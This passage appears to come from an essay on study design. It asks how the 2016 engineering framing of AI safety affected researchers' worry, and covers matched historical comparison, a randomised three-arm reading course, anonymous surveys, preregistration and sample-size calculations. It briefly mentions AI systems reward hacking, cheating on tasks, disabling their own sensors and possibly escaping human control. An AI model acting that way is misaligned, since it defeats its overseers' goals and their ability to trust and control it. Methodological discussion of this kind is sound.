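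Many researchers will have said nothing about catastrophe before 2016, so the fairest approach is to do the calculation twice, once counting all of these silent researchers as previously worried and once counting none of them.

In an invented example, 50 of 200 entrants had expressed concern before 2016, 70 had expressed doubt or indifference, and 80 had left no record. Later, 120 are worried: all 50 who had expressed concern, 15 of the 70 who had been doubtful or indifferent, and 55 of the 80 with no record. If all 80 people with no record had been worried before, prior concern was 65% and 15 people became worried. If none of them had, prior concern was 25% and 70 people became worried. So between 15 and 70 people became worried, or 7.5% to 35% of the entrants.

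The range for the matches would probably be wider, because people with no interest in a subject rarely write about it. Old emails and private notes could narrow both ranges, if their owners agreed to share them. Asking people what they used to think would also fill gaps, but the researchers should report those answers separately because memory is unreliable.

### Assigning newcomers at random

The forward-looking study would avoid most of these problems by deciding who encounters the framing. It could recruit students at the start of a machine learning degree and offer them a paid reading course without mentioning AI safety in the advertisement. A random draw would then give each student one of three sets of material:

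- Engineering only: reward hacking, safe exploration, distributional shift and similar problems, with examples from existing systems and no discussion of superintelligence or extinction.
- Catastrophe-led: the argument that very capable AI could escape human control, followed by research meant to prevent this.
- Unrelated: a machine learning topic of similar difficulty, such as making models run faster.

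Comparing the engineering group with the unrelated group would test the effect of the engineering framing. Comparing it with the catastrophe-led group would show whether leaving out extinction ultimately persuades more people or just avoids offending them. The three courses would need equally good teachers and equally long readings. Students should discuss the material only with others in their own group, since a friendly seminar full of worried people might influence them more than the readings do.

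*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a similar design on a small scale. Participants give their views on AI, read a randomly chosen briefing packet, and answer again. Four of the packets vary the kind of AI system and whether the language treats it like a person, and a fifth, called "Doomsday", contains articles about severe, large-scale risks. Such an experiment could easily include a packet based on the 2016 paper, but one sitting is too short to imitate a year spent working on safety.

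The organisers would ask participants the same questions at the start and again a year or more later, covering the chance of a catastrophe, the usefulness of present work and the priority it deserves. If the engineering group's answers rise only on usefulness, the framing has convinced researchers that the problem is more tractable without making unworried researchers worried.

The opening questions could influence the results, because asking students about extinction introduces an idea that the engineering material leaves out. The organisers could hide the extinction question among others about pandemics, nuclear weapons and jobs. They could also give a random half of each group the questions only at the end, to see whether asking them early made a difference.

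### Private answers and a plan fixed in advance

Students may give a worried answer because they think the teacher wants one, or hide a real fear to avoid looking foolish, so the organisation that teaches the material should never see individual answers. Woodside describes a partial solution from the 2022 programme. Students completed an anonymous survey, then had to confirm in a separate form that they had done so before receiving their final stipend. All 63 graduates responded. A study that compares each person's answers over time can't be fully anonymous, but an outside group could link the answers using codes and keep the names from the teachers.

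Another method conceals each person's view even from the people running the survey. A random half of the respondents see four unrelated statements and report only how many they agree with. The others see the same four plus "AI could plausibly cause human extinction". If the average count is 1.9 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, about 30% of people agree with the extra statement. This method needs many more respondents than a direct question, so it would work best as a check on whether people answer the direct question honestly.

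The organisers should also preregister the study, which means publishing their hypotheses and methods before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose whichever definition of "worried" gave the result they wanted. Three beliefs, three possible cut-offs and two follow-up dates allow 18 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 60% (1 − 0.95¹⁸). For the historical study, the researchers would need to fix the list of entrants, the grading scale and the treatment of silence before anyone looked at the later statements.

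### How many people each study needs

Suppose 20% of the unrelated group would be worried after a year, and the engineering material raises this to 30%. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm if the material does nothing, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With 20% and 30%, the answer is about 290 people per group.

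If only half of the students engage with the material and it has no effect on the rest, the expected share rises to 25% instead of 30%. The study then needs about 1,090 people per group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number required.

Leaving out the students who didn't do the reading would bring selection back in, because those who finish a course about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who give up. Engagement could also differ between courses. Field cites interviews with around 100 AI experts in which Vael Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical to philosophical material. The main comparison should therefore count every student in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they read anything.

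Three groups of 290 come to 870 people. If 40% dropped out before the final survey, about the same share as in the 2022 summer programme, the organisers would have to recruit 1,450. If only half of the participants engaged, they would need 3,270 people to complete the final survey, which would mean recruiting about 5,450.

For comparison, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated in October 2026 that "something like two to three thousand people" work full time on making AI go well, which includes more than machine learning safety research. The larger version of the experiment would therefore need more people than now work in the whole field. It would have to recruit ordinary machine learning students at many universities, who would also be better subjects because fewer of them have already made up their minds.

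The historical study can't recruit anyone new, and the field was much smaller then. OpenAI had three or four safety staff in 2017, the 2015 grants drew fewer than 300 applicants, and Silva's figures show roughly 35 safety papers for 2020. These numbers don't count everyone in the field, but they make it unlikely that thousands of people entered between 2016 and 2018.

With 200 entrants and 200 matches, the study could reliably distinguish a rate of about 20% from one of 32%. Matching each entrant with four people instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable gap from 12 points to about ten. The study would probably miss a five-point effect even if every entrant had left a complete record, and uncertainty about silent people would make the effect even harder to detect.

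### Why today's newcomers may not stand in for those of 2016

The experiment would measure how the engineering framing affects people now. A student starting a machine learning degree today has probably used a capable chatbot and heard famous scientists warn about extinction. The unrelated group would therefore have heard about AI risk too, and the engineering group would keep hearing the catastrophic argument outside the course. Some students may already be worried, which would leave fewer whose minds the material could change.

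In 2016, the standing of the people who wrote the paper may also have swayed readers more than the five problems did. An experiment can't recreate the surprise of seeing respected researchers take safety seriously, now that large companies advertise safety jobs. But the problems may be more persuasive today, because students can watch a widely used AI system cheat on a task, whereas readers in 2016 had to imagine a cleaning robot disabling its own vision. The framing could therefore have been either more or less persuasive in 2016 than in a new experiment, so a clear result from today's students would not settle how it affected researchers then.
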